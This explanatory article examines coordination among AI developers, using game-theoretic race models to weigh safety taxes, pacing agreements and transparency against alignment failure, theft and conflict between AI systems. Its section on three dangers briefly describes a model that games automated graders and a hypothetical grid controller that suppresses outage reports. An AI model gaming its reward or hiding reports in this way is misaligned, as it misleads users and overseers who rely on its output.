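# Coordination among AI developers as a way to reduce alignment failures, malevolent control and conflict between AI systems

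## What coordination means here and which dangers it is meant to reduce

Coordination among AI developers means that the companies and state projects building advanced artificial intelligence (AI) make some decisions jointly, or that each bases some decisions on what the others do. For example, two companies coordinate when they agree to hold back their new systems until both have finished testing. A company that holds back regardless of what its rival does is showing restraint instead, and usually has to give up more. Researchers have proposed coordination to reduce three dangers: AI systems that work against their makers' intentions, malicious people taking control of advanced AI, and destructive conflict between AI systems from different developers. How much coordination can achieve depends partly on risk awareness, meaning how likely and how severe developers believe these dangers to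 be, and on what each developer knows about the others' beliefs.

### The developers in late 2026

Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, lead at the frontier, meaning the most capable AI systems that exist at a given time. All three released new flagship models in November 2026. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on the 9th, Google released Gemini 4 Carbon on the 10th and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on the 17th. The research institute Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of capability, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the best public models of Anthropic and OpenAI tie on it at about 174. Other rankings have a single leader, but not always the same one. Zvi, a commentator, notes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Claude Fable 5.2 leads the index of the testing firm Artificial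 Analysis at its maximum setting, but that the top models tie at 62 at a more moderate one. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on their own benchmark of commercially valuable work. Meta, Alibaba and several other Chinese developers follow, some of them not far behind. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, two Chinese models that anyone can download, capable of many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. All these comparisons cover only public models, but the frontier also includes unreleased ones. Parekh reports that OpenAI has published a score for an internal model that already surpasses anything it sells.

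### Three dangers

An alignment failure occurs when an AI system pursues something other than what its developer intended and causes serious harm. GPT-6.2 Astra, which is already on sale, shows a milder, related problem. Zvi found it very good at producing what an automated grader would rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This behaviour wastes an afternoon in a coding session, but it could be a disaster in a system that runs a power grid. For example, a controller rewarded for a low number of reported outages might learn to suppress the reports. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives a case of this type, a faulty reward function in a critical system, as an example of an AI disaster that would harm far more people than the developer and its customers.

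Malevolent control means control of advanced AI by people who intend great harm or want to seize power. They may steal a system, misuse it while working for the developer, or take over the developer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber is one model that could be dangerous in their hands. In testing, it found 81 serious and previously unknown flaws in the Firefox web browser, and OpenAI lets only approved security customers use it, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports. An approved customer can report such flaws for repair, but a thief with a copy of the model could keep them secret and use them to break into computers. The better the model follows instructions, the more useful it is to the thief. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023), a paper on the ways in which progress in alignment can fall short, calls this the bad principal problem, where the principal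 is the person or body whose wishes the system carries out.

A bargaining failure occurs when two parties end up in a costly conflict even though an agreement existed that both would have preferred. Torges (2021), in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, argues that AI systems could fail in this way, with catastrophic results, even if each served its developer faithfully. His analogy is the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when the American and Soviet governments came to the brink of nuclear war although both regarded it as a moral catastrophe. Two AI systems, each loyal to its own government, could face a similar standoff over territory. One refuses any settlement that gives its side less than half, while the other applies a different standard of fairness and insists on 60 percent. No division satisfies both systems, so they could go to war even though both governments would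 prefer either division.

These dangers are distinct, and reducing one can leave the others unchanged. For example, perfectly aligning a system does not make it safer if a thief controls it, and securing servers against theft does not resolve a standoff between AI systems over territory.

### What one developer can do alone, and what takes several

A technical intervention is a change that one developer can make to its AI systems or their training without anyone else's consent, such as a better alignment method or a filter that blocks dangerous requests. Much of the work on AI safety consists of such changes. But they protect people only from the systems of developers that adopt them, and a developer adopts them only to the extent that its own interests or conscience motivate it.

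An improvement in safety can leave society worse off. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* describes a dangerous valley, in which a system is safe enough for its developer to want to release it but not safe enough for society to benefit. This happens because of an externality, a cost that falls on people other than the one who decides. Suppose a system would earn its developer $50 million in profit, but an accident would cost the developer $1 billion and everybody else $100 billion. If the chance of an accident is 10 percent, the developer's expected loss is $100 million, so it doesn't release the system. If better alignment cuts the chance to 2 percent, the developer's expected loss falls to $20 million and the release becomes profitable, but everybody else now faces an expected loss of $2 billion. Enough further alignment work would make the release good for society too, but a developer in a hurry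 has little reason to wait for it.

Coordination works on what developers do to and with one another. It can take these forms:

- Common limits on pace. Developers agree how fast capability may grow, or agree to pause when a test result crosses a line that they drew beforehand, so that work on alignment can keep up.
- Common safety standards, under which every developer runs the same tests and meets the same minimum before a release.
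- Shared safety findings. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists joint testing of systems, reports to one another of incidents and near misses, and the exchange of alignment methods.
- Shared security, in which developers warn one another of intruders and protect their models to the same level. This form is aimed above all at malevolent control, since a thief will go to the weakest door.
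- Compatible systems: the developers build separate AI systems but match their ways of bargaining closely enough to avoid costly conflict.
- A joint system, which former rivals build together in place of several separate ones. With a single system there is no second one to fight.

None of the first five forms requires developers to stop competing. Askell and colleagues stress that companies can agree not to undercut one another on safety while still competing in research and products, which management researchers call "coopetition". Shared limits on pace come closest to requiring developers to stop competing, because much of their competition is over speed.

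### The safety tax

The safety tax, often called the alignment tax, is the money, time or capability a developer gives up by building the safer version of a system. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* separates a performance tax (the safer system does some tasks worse), a development tax (the cost of researchers, computing power and human feedback) and a time-to-deployment tax (the delay in deploying the system).

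Suppose two developers are each about to release a system that will earn $100 million a month. A safer version needs two more months and $30 million of testing. A developer that waits alone forgoes $200 million in sales, pays $30 million for testing, and loses customers worth, say, another $150 million to its rival. Its safety tax is $380 million, not counting any loss of performance. If both developers wait the same two months, neither loses customers to the other, and the tax falls to $230 million each. A technical intervention would reduce other parts of the tax. For example, a testing method that took one month instead of two would save $100 million in delayed sales, whatever the rival did.

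The alignment researcher Paul Christiano draws much the same distinction. The EA Forum's *alignment tax* summarizes him as separating ways of getting developers to pay the tax, including coordination among them, from ways of reducing it. The two work together, since a small tax is easier to agree on than a large one. In the example, though, developers face the $150 million loss in customers only because they decide separately, and a rule that binds every developer removes that loss without any advance in alignment.

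### Two games

Whether developers will accept the tax depends on what each gains by avoiding it. Game theory has two standard models for this. In both, two developers, A and B, choose at the same time between being careful and rushing. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's; higher is better. A pair of choices is stable (a Nash equilibrium) if neither developer can do better by changing its choice while the other's stays the same.

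The prisoner's dilemma has these payoffs:

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A rushes | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A gets one point more by rushing than by being careful, whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B is careful, and 2 instead of 1 if B rushes. The same is true for B, so both rush and get 2, although both would have got 3 by being careful. Promising to be careful doesn't change this, because a developer that believes its rival's promise still gains a point by breaking its own.

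The assurance game, also called the stag hunt, has slightly different payoffs:

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A rushes | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A now gets 4 by being careful and only 3 by rushing, so it stays careful, and so does B. If B rushes, A gets 1 by being careful and 2 by rushing, so it rushes too. It is therefore stable for both to be careful, but also for both to rush. Two developers that would both prefer to be careful can end up racing simply because each fears that the other will race.

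When A is unsure what B will do, A's best choice can depend on how much it trusts B. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B being careful. Askell and colleagues assume that a company cooperates when it expects a higher payoff from doing so. In the assurance game, A expects 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p* from being careful and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p* from rushing, so being careful is better when *p* is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, A expects 1 + 2*p* from being careful and 2 + 2*p* from rushing. Rushing is better by one point at every value of *p*, however much A trusts B.

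Changing the payoffs does close it. Suppose a fine or a loss of reputation takes two points from a developer that rushes while its rival is careful. In the prisoner's dilemma, its payoff then drops from 4 to 2, below the 3 it would get by staying careful, and the game becomes an assurance game. Repeating the game can have a similar effect, as Askell and colleagues note, because a developer that cheats now may face retaliation later. Awareness of risk can also have this effect, because a developer that expects a rushed system to end in disaster for itself will not value rushing alone at 4.

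Real developers do not fit either table exactly. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that caution comes in degrees, that a company may neglect safety without deciding to, and that rivals often cannot tell whether others are keeping an agreement. They also leave open whether the AI race will turn out to be a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain from joint cooperation but each expects to do better by defecting. Some authors use "coordination problem" more narrowly than "coordination" is used here. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, for instance, applies the term to cases in which individual and collective interests mostly align, and treats competitive races separately.

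### Where the idea comes from

An early formal treatment is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models teams that can reach advanced AI sooner by skimping on safety. The paper discusses coordination in only a few lines. It suggests that teams could build trust, share discoveries or merge their projects, and that they might agree to move away from the Nash equilibrium when it is especially dangerous.

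Six years later, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield took up the subject while working at OpenAI. Their paper considered companies that face customers, courts and regulators instead of abstract teams. They named five factors that favour cooperation and derived four strategies from them: communicating risks and benefits, technical collaboration, more transparency, and incentives to meet standards. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) presented these strategies to the public that July. The term *alignment tax* spread at about the same time. Wiktionary's entry traces it to a talk that Christiano gave in August 2019, in which he credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky.

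A separate line of work began with the AI systems rather than the race between developers. In the 2019 research agenda *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, Jesse Clifton asked how to prevent catastrophic failures of cooperation among powerful AI systems once they exist. In an article written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, and announced on 9 March 2021, Stefan Torges argued that developers are better placed to settle this problem beforehand than their systems will be afterwards. His proposal for a joint system connects the two lines of work because, he observes, it would also deal with the race.

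## How competition affects safety and speed

The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game take their payoffs as given. Three models derive the payoffs from more basic quantities, such as the advantage a developer gains by cutting corners, the speed of safety research and the size of the prize for arriving first. Developers choose how careful to be in the first model, from 2013, and how fast to go in the other two, from September and November 2026.

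### Cutting corners to win

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each developer has a random capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow development, so a developer's score in the race is *c* − *s*, and only the developer with the highest score builds the AI system. The system works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a catastrophe. A developer values its own success at 1, a catastrophe at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. It doesn't care who wins if *e* = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a catastrophe if *e* = 1.

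Suppose two developers know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake only by choosing less than *s* − *d*. Its system would then work with a probability just under *s* − *d*, so overtaking is worth about *s* − *d* to it. Staying behind is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, the chance that the leader's system works times the value of a rival's success. Overtaking therefore pays when

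*s* − *d* > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*.

The leader chooses *s* = *d*/*e*, capped at 1. If it were more cautious, it would lose the race, and if it were less cautious, it would take extra risk without gaining anything.

With a lead of *d* = 0.2 and enmity of *e* = 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of a catastrophe is 80 percent. If *e* = 0.4, the leader chooses 0.5, and the chance falls to 50 percent. The follower could then overtake by cutting its own safety to 0.3, but it would gain nothing, because overtaking would be worth 0.3 to it and letting the leader win is worth the same (0.6 × 0.5). Once enmity falls to 0.2, the leader takes full precautions.

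These cases involve the same technology and differ only in how bad it is to lose. Agreements that make losing less bad should therefore make the winner more careful. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the public-capability case to one such agreement, in which developers promise to share extreme profits. The promise lowers *e* if the losers of the race are among the recipients.

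More developers usually make the race more dangerous, because the runner-up is then likely to be closer to the leader. With *e* = 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives an average chance of catastrophe of 67 percent for two developers and 83 percent for five. The one exception is when each developer knows only its own capability and skill counts for much more than corner-cutting. More developers can then reduce the danger, because only weak developers take risks, and a weak developer seldom wins against many others.

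### Knowing how strong a rival is

The most surprising result of the 2013 paper concerns information. Let *µ* be the top of the range from which chance draws capabilities. A high *µ* means that skill matters more than corner-cutting. For two developers, the paper's formulas give these average chances of catastrophe:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everybody knows both |
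|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The last column repeats itself because only the ratio of *µ* to *e* matters when capabilities are public. The race is always safest when developers know nothing about capabilities, including their own. A developer that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, so the winner is dangerous only when both developers are weak. When capabilities are public, the winner takes risks whenever its rival is close behind, however strong both are. If *µ* is high, a close rival is more common than two weak developers, so public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge. If enmity and *µ* are both low, public knowledge can be safer, as in the lower row. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that developers should share what they know about capabilities when enmity and the importance of skill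 are low, and keep it secret otherwise. They add that secrecy could hinder trust.

Their result depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) includes luck in its model of two states racing for a dangerous technology, such as advanced AI. The decisiveness of the race, *m*, determines how much a lead improves a state's chance of winning. A state that leads by 0.2 in the final score has a 60 percent chance of winning at *m* = 2 and a 77 percent chance at *m* = 6, and is practically certain to win at *m* = 50. In the paper's simulation with an enmity of 0.9, public capabilities are safer than private ones below *m* = 6 and more dangerous above it.

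Public information about capabilities can lower or raise risk. If states learn that they are far apart, the weaker one has little reason to gamble, but if they learn that they are close, both cut corners. When luck matters a lot, cutting corners improves the chance of winning only slightly, so even close rivals stay fairly careful and public information lowers risk overall. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) likewise states that revealing capabilities reduces risk unless rivalry is intense and cutting corners almost guarantees victory.

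Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with cases from the Cold War. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States built quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate public figures might have prevented that build-up. By contrast, the launch of Sputnik in October 1957 sped up the American satellite programme by revealing a close race. President Eisenhower, who had not treated the programme as urgent, gave it priority, and the first American satellite followed four months later. These cases show that both effects can occur, but they do not test the model, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate it and nobody can measure *m* for a missile race.

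Measuring *m* is no easier for AI. The leading American developers are close together, and in a decisive race public information does harm when the gap is small. So far the lead has passed back and forth without driving anyone out of the market, which suggests that *m* is low. But a developer that expects its next system to take over most of its research may still believe that the next lead will be final, and its choice depends on what it believes *m* to be.

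In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who fell behind turned to unsafe development, which gives some support to the idea that weaker competitors take more risks. The finding comes from an analysis that the researchers had not registered in advance. An unsafe choice also endangered only the player who made it, whereas in a real race others would share the harm.

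A leader might persuade a laggard to stop taking risks by giving it some technology in return for leaving the race. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* cites a model in which the leader gains from this trade, provided the two are not too close. But the gift could also increase the danger if it helps the laggard catch up. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of when states deploy technologies before learning how to reduce their risks, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, leaves a risky technology unused unless it catches up with the leader.

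Two other assumptions of the 2013 model need correcting. First, it assumes that only the winner can cause a catastrophe, but several developers now run powerful systems at the same time. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions affect the risk too and find that the danger grows, because each side keeps less of the benefit of its own care. Second, it assumes that each developer chooses its safety level once and cannot respond to what the other does. This rules out the simplest kind of agreement, in which each side holds back as long as the other does.

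### Racing and pacing

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two developers who can each set their speed anywhere from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing) at any moment. A safety threshold, the level of capability that alignment research and institutions can cope with, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. No catastrophe can occur while the more capable developer is at or below the threshold. When that developer is above it, both face the same hazard, which is the rate per unit of time at which a catastrophe occurs, given that none has occurred yet. The hazard may grow with the distance above the threshold. A catastrophe permanently ends both developers' profits.

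Until then, a developer's profit grows at a rate of *α* times its own speed minus *β* times its rival's speed, with *α* larger than *β*. So a developer gains from its own progress and loses from its rival's, but both gain if they advance at the same speed. Both developers discount future profit at a rate *r*.

Suppose that both start exactly at the threshold, each earning profit at a rate of 1. If they pace, they move together at speed *g* and run no risk, and their profits grow at the rate *g*(*α* − *β*). A stream of profit that grows at a steady rate is worth 1 divided by the discount rate minus the growth rate, so

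value of joint pacing = 1 / (*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)).

If they race, their profits grow faster, at the rate *α* − *β*. But they now face a hazard *λ*, which acts like extra discounting, because future profit arrives only if no catastrophe comes first:

value of joint racing = 1 / (*r* + *λ* − (*α* − *β*)).

Pacing pays at least as much if its denominator is no larger, that is, if *r* − *g*(*α* − *β*) ≤ *r* + *λ* − (*α* − *β*). Rearranging gives

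*λ* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*).

The right-hand side is the extra growth both developers get by moving at speed 1 instead of *g*. The true hazard may rise as the developers race further from the threshold, so Fudenberg and Koh define *λ* as an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing worth as much as it is under the true hazard.

In one of their examples, *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 0.5. Joint pacing is then worth 1/2.5 = 0.40, and the condition for it to pay is a hazard of at least 0.5. Three different hazards lead to three different situations:

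| Effective hazard | Value of joint racing | Value of joint pacing | Which of the two is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.40 | Only racing |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.40 | Both |
| 1.2 | 0.31 | 0.40 | Only pacing |

At a hazard of 0.9, both developers would be better off pacing, yet racing is also stable. If a developer at the threshold slows from 1 to *g* while its rival races regardless, it gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)*α*. This is 1 in the example, so slowing is worthwhile only if the hazard it avoids is greater than 1. If both slow down, each loses only (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), or 0.5, because the rival's slower progress offsets part of the loss. Fudenberg and Koh calculate that a slightly more capable developer gets 0.3396 if it paces until its racing rival catches up and then races too, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start.

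Between the two limits, the developers are in an assurance game. Some heads of AI companies have described their position in similar terms. In an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recall that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if all his competitors paused too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

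For the public, the situation below the lower limit is worse than a prisoner's dilemma. Unlike the prisoners, who would both gain from an agreement, the two developers both earn more by racing and have no reason to seek one. They prefer racing because a catastrophe costs them only their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if developers also took other people's losses into account.

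Timing also matters, because developers that have already passed the threshold have to pause until safety catches up, and they face the hazard throughout the wait. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the other numbers as before, the model's formulas imply that pausing is worthwhile only if the frontier is less than about 0.06 above the threshold. Two developers racing from the threshold cover that distance in about an eighth of a unit of time. After that, they do better to keep racing, even though both would have preferred never to start.

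Technical interventions affect the outcome through *g*. If better alignment methods raise *g* from 0.5 to 0.8, the two limits fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.2 and 0.4, so only pacing is now stable at a constant hazard of 0.9. Safety research can make an agreement easier to keep, or even unnecessary. But if the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain stable even when safety advances almost as fast as capability can advance.

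The model does not specify its unit of time. A discount rate of 3 means that profit one unit from now is worth only 5 percent of profit today, which is unrealistic if the unit is a year. The model also assumes that both developers know where the threshold is and how large the hazard is, but real developers know neither. One developer may believe that the hazard is 0.3 while the other believes it is 0.9, and they then have no shared calculation that favors pacing. In the middle region, both outcomes are possible, and the model does not predict which will occur.

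### Progress that rivals cannot see

Developers finish systems before they release them, which Fudenberg and Koh model as a lag *L* between building a capability and deploying it. The rival sees the capability only when it is deployed, which is also when the capability starts to affect profits and risk. Each developer paces until it sees something inconsistent with its rival pacing, then races forever.

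A developer that cheats can race undetected for the length of the lag. By the time its rival notices, it leads by (1 − *g*)*L*, and the rival never closes the gap because both then move at top speed. A longer lag therefore makes cheating more attractive. With the numbers above, their formula allows joint pacing for lags up to about 0.61 units of time if the hazard is a constant 0.9, but only up to about 0.09 if it is 0.6. Developers that see less danger in racing therefore have to detect cheating much sooner for an agreement to hold. If the hazard is below 0.5, no lag is short enough, and if it is 1 or more, pacing is possible at any lag. Joint racing also remains possible at every lag.

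Fudenberg and Koh infer that developers can benefit from revealing internal progress before deployment. An outside body, such as the testing organisation METR, could reveal this progress for them by following research inside the company as an embedded evaluator.

This differs from the 2013 model, in which ignorance was safest, because developers can do different things with the information. In the 2013 model, a developer learns how strong its rival is and then makes a single choice, so learning that the race is close can only lead it to choose less safety. In the model with a lag, a developer learns whether its rival has kept to the pace and can respond to a breach, and the prospect of that response deters cheating. An evaluator that confirmed a developer's compliance without publishing its exact capabilities might provide this deterrent without revealing that the race is close. Emery-Xu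 and colleagues also say that information would play a different role under agreements, which let states make their conduct depend on one another's.

Faster detection isn't always better, even when developers can respond. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study two developers who can stop but not restart, and who learn of each other's stop after a random delay. If the delay is usually long, a developer's rival won't respond to its stop in time. Racing forever can then be stable, and it makes a catastrophe certain. Fudenberg and Koh also model developers who are unsure whether their rival is rational or would never stop. When trust is low, both always race, and when it is intermediate, they may either race or stop immediately.

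At these intermediate levels, quicker detection means that a developer loses little by waiting for its rival to stop first, because it will soon know when the rival has stopped. If both reason this way, neither stops first. Improving detection can therefore eliminate the outcome in which both stop at once, and only a further improvement restores it. Partial transparency might do harm, although this result depends on stops being permanent. Developers who can resume at any time, as in the September model, risk less by stopping first.

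### The prize for arriving first

A developer has two separate incentives to move fast. It may win a prize by arriving before its rivals, and others bear part of the resulting danger. Gan (2026) tries to measure each incentive in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*.

His three developers go through a takeoff period, which begins when an AI system automates machine-learning engineering and ends when one surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer gives a fixed share of its computing power to capability research and 5 percent to safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers. A developer that gives a larger share to capability research finishes the period sooner, but leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up and reduce the risk of a catastrophe. A catastrophe at any one developer destroys the business of all three. If none occurs, each keeps its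 company, and one also wins a commercial prize worth as much as the three companies together. A year's head start multiplies a developer's odds of winning the prize against a rival by about 2.5, so finishing first does not guarantee it.

Gan defines the hurdle as the amount by which a month of delay must reduce the cumulative hazard before a developer accepts the delay. A racing developer that delays by a month loses 0.25 percent through discounting and another 2.5 percent through a worse chance at the prize, or 2.75 percent in all. The benefit of the lower hazard is spread over three developers, and each counts only its own third, so the hazard must fall by three times 2.75 percent, or about 8.3 percent, before a developer will wait on its own.

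The calculation is different under a common rule that sets the same research share for everyone. All three arrive together, so delay costs nobody a chance at the prize, and the whole reduction in hazard counts. The hurdle is then only the 0.25 percent from discounting, a thirty-third of the racing hurdle. The two hurdles lead to very different speeds:

| Situation | Share of computing power for capability research | Takeoff period in months | Chance of catastrophe |
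|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Each counts all the hazard its own research adds, but the prize still rewards speed | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| The prize no longer rewards speed, but each still counts a third of the hazard | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |

The 37 months follow from Gan's formula for arrival dates. Removing the prize for speed closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule if it happens before developers count the full hazard, but only 39 percent if they already do. The order matters because the prize and the undercounted hazard multiply each other. A developer that counts a third of the hazard acts as if every gain from speed, including the prize, were three times as large. Averaged over both orders, the prize accounts for 65 percent of the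 gap, but this falls to 44 percent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75. The prize is therefore the main cause of racing only under rather pessimistic assumptions.

The full common rule is close to a halt in capability research. Takeoff still ends after 69 months because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months whatever developers do. By then it has grown almost 3,000-fold, so 0.06 percent of a developer's stock is more than its entire stock at the beginning. But companies that had nearly given up building better models might not keep buying chips at that rate. The last row of the table shows a more plausible agreement, which limits the delay to a year and still reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 47 percent.

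As in the 2013 model, more developers make the race worse. With two developers, each would put 11 percent of its computing power into research, and the chance of catastrophe would be 53 percent. With four, each would put in 95 percent, the most the model allows, and the chance would be 81 percent. These figures assume that the total hazard at a given research share does not depend on the number of developers. If each additional developer adds hazard, each may slow down somewhat, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated, which range from one to five developers.

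### One developer's restraint and a common rule

A developer worried about the race could slow down alone, but in Gan's model this helps only a little. If one of the three developers cuts its research share to the 0.06 percent set by the common rule, its rivals cut theirs from 50 percent to 35. The chance of catastrophe then falls from 75 percent to 57, only 27 percent of the reduction from the common rule. Milder restraint has similar results. If one developer limits its research share to 10 percent, the chance falls to 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if a rule holds all three to that limit.

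A developer that slows down cannot count on its rivals to do the same. When one developer drops back, each of the others has a better chance at the prize. That gives it more to lose in a catastrophe, but also changes what an extra month of lead is worth. In response to a small act of restraint, rivals slow down if the prize is large compared with the value of a company and speed up if the prize is comparatively small. Gan's main case is exactly on the boundary between the two, so a small act of restraint leaves the rivals' speed unchanged. Only drastic restraint slows them to 35 percent.

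In Gan's model, a joint promise to slow down would fail without enforcement, since each developer would gain by speeding up again. This is partly because developers choose one research share for the entire takeoff period and cannot react when a rival breaks its promise. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, developers can react, and the threat of renewed racing may be enough to keep them to the agreed pace without an outside enforcer. In both models, a developer may lose by slowing down alone even when developers would gain by slowing down together. The models differ on whether developers need a binding rule or only the ability to watch one another and respond quickly.

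### Complete openness

Gan finds one other arrangement that slows the race as much as a common rule does, in which every developer immediately publishes all its capability findings. No developer can then get ahead, so speed no longer wins the prize. Because all developers work at the same frontier, each one's research brings everyone's arrival forward and raises everyone's hazard in the same proportion. A developer deciding how much to contribute therefore weighs the whole added hazard against the whole gain in time, as someone setting a common rule would. The hurdle falls to 0.25 percent as a result.

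Developers who published their research would give away the source of their lead, which goes much further than telling rivals how capable their systems are or letting an evaluator watch their development. Delaying publication or keeping some research private restores some of the advantage of being first. The model leaves out foreign rivals, who would also receive the findings, and malicious people, who could read them too. An arrangement that removes the motive for racing might therefore make malevolent control easier.

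Gan also applies his model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord does not limit speed, so each developer still gains as much by going faster, and in the model the race does not slow down. The audits could still reduce the danger by increasing safety work, although racing developers would offset part of the added safety by going faster. Gan does not measure how well the audits would work.

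### What the numbers rest on

Gan's inputs are illustrative. The 18 months, the 75 percent chance of catastrophe and the number of developers come from a judgement-based worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes a research share of 50 percent under racing, and adjusts the strength of the contest for the prize until developers choose that share. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be for developers to race at that speed, but does not predict how hard they will race. The comparison between 18 and 69 months is a calculation within this scenario, not a forecast of what an agreement would achieve.

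For some inputs, including takeoff periods shorter than about 13 months, the calibration fails because no strength of the contest makes 50 percent research a stable choice. Delay gives safety research more time but also adds months with dangerous systems in operation. A short takeoff concentrates the same total danger in fewer months, so each additional month of exposure adds more danger and waiting reduces the hazard less. The failure does not mean that developers stop racing in short takeoffs. If Gan keeps the strength of the contest at its original value instead of refitting it, developers in a 9-month or 12-month takeoff race at the maximum of 95 percent. These short takeoffs are relevant because the median forecasts he cites for this period run from 9 to 18 months.

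The calibration also fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 percent. Delay then saves so little that discounting and the uncounted share of the hazard push developers past 50 percent research, even without a prize for speed. Gan reports that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent for catastrophe, but he argues that the figure for a full-speed takeoff should be higher. Readers who accept the survey figures without this adjustment cannot use his results on the role of the prize.

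The case for slowing down also depends on how much safety research accomplishes in the extra time. In Gan's model, if that research adds no knowledge over time, delay only prolongs exposure to dangerous systems, and even a common rule chosen to maximize the developers' joint payoff would not slow them down. Fudenberg and Koh build a similar condition into their model by letting the safety threshold rise steadily on its own. Neither paper provides evidence that real safety research will sustain such progress.

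## How awareness of danger changes what developers do

Nobody can observe the true hazard of racing, so developers act on what they believe it to be. If they come to believe it exceeds the limits that Fudenberg and Koh calculated, they should prefer to pace. But each developer's choice also depends on what it thinks its rivals believe.

### From a dilemma to an assurance game

In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a developer gets 4 for rushing alone, 3 if both are careful, 2 if both rush and 1 for being careful alone. Suppose that a disaster would leave both developers with 0, and that both believe a disaster has probability *q* if at least one of them rushes. Every payoff that involves rushing then shrinks by a factor of 1 − *q*. If *q* is 40 percent, the game becomes:

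| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 0.6, 2.4 |
| A rushes | 2.4, 0.6 | 1.2, 1.2 |

This is now an assurance game, in which A does better by being careful if B is careful, but still does better by rushing if B rushes, because it faces the danger anyway. The change happens at *q* = 25 percent, where rushing alone is worth 4 × 0.75 = 3, the same as both being careful.

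Above 25 percent, A's best choice depends on *p*, the probability it assigns to B being careful. Comparing A's expected payoffs shows that being careful is better when

*p* > (1 − *q*) / 3*q*.

A therefore needs less trust in B when it sees more danger. It has to be 78 percent sure of B if it puts the chance of disaster at 30 percent, 50 percent sure at 40 percent, and 22 percent sure at 60 percent.

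Awareness of danger can discourage rushing even more if the danger grows when a second developer rushes. Suppose the chance of disaster is 40 percent when one developer rushes and 80 percent when both do. If B rushes, A gets 0.6 by being careful and only 0.4 by rushing, so A stays careful whatever B does.

### What each developer thinks the other believes

Now suppose A puts the chance of disaster at 40 percent and B puts it at 20 percent. B expects 3.2 from rushing alone and 3 from joint care, so it rushes whatever A does. If A knows this, it rushes too. A also rushes if B is just as worried but A doesn't know it, and B may rush because it expects A to make this mistake. To avoid such misunderstandings, the developers need common knowledge of their concern, meaning that each knows the other is worried, knows that the other knows this, and so on. Askell and colleagues think this common knowledge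 could be critical for starting cooperation.

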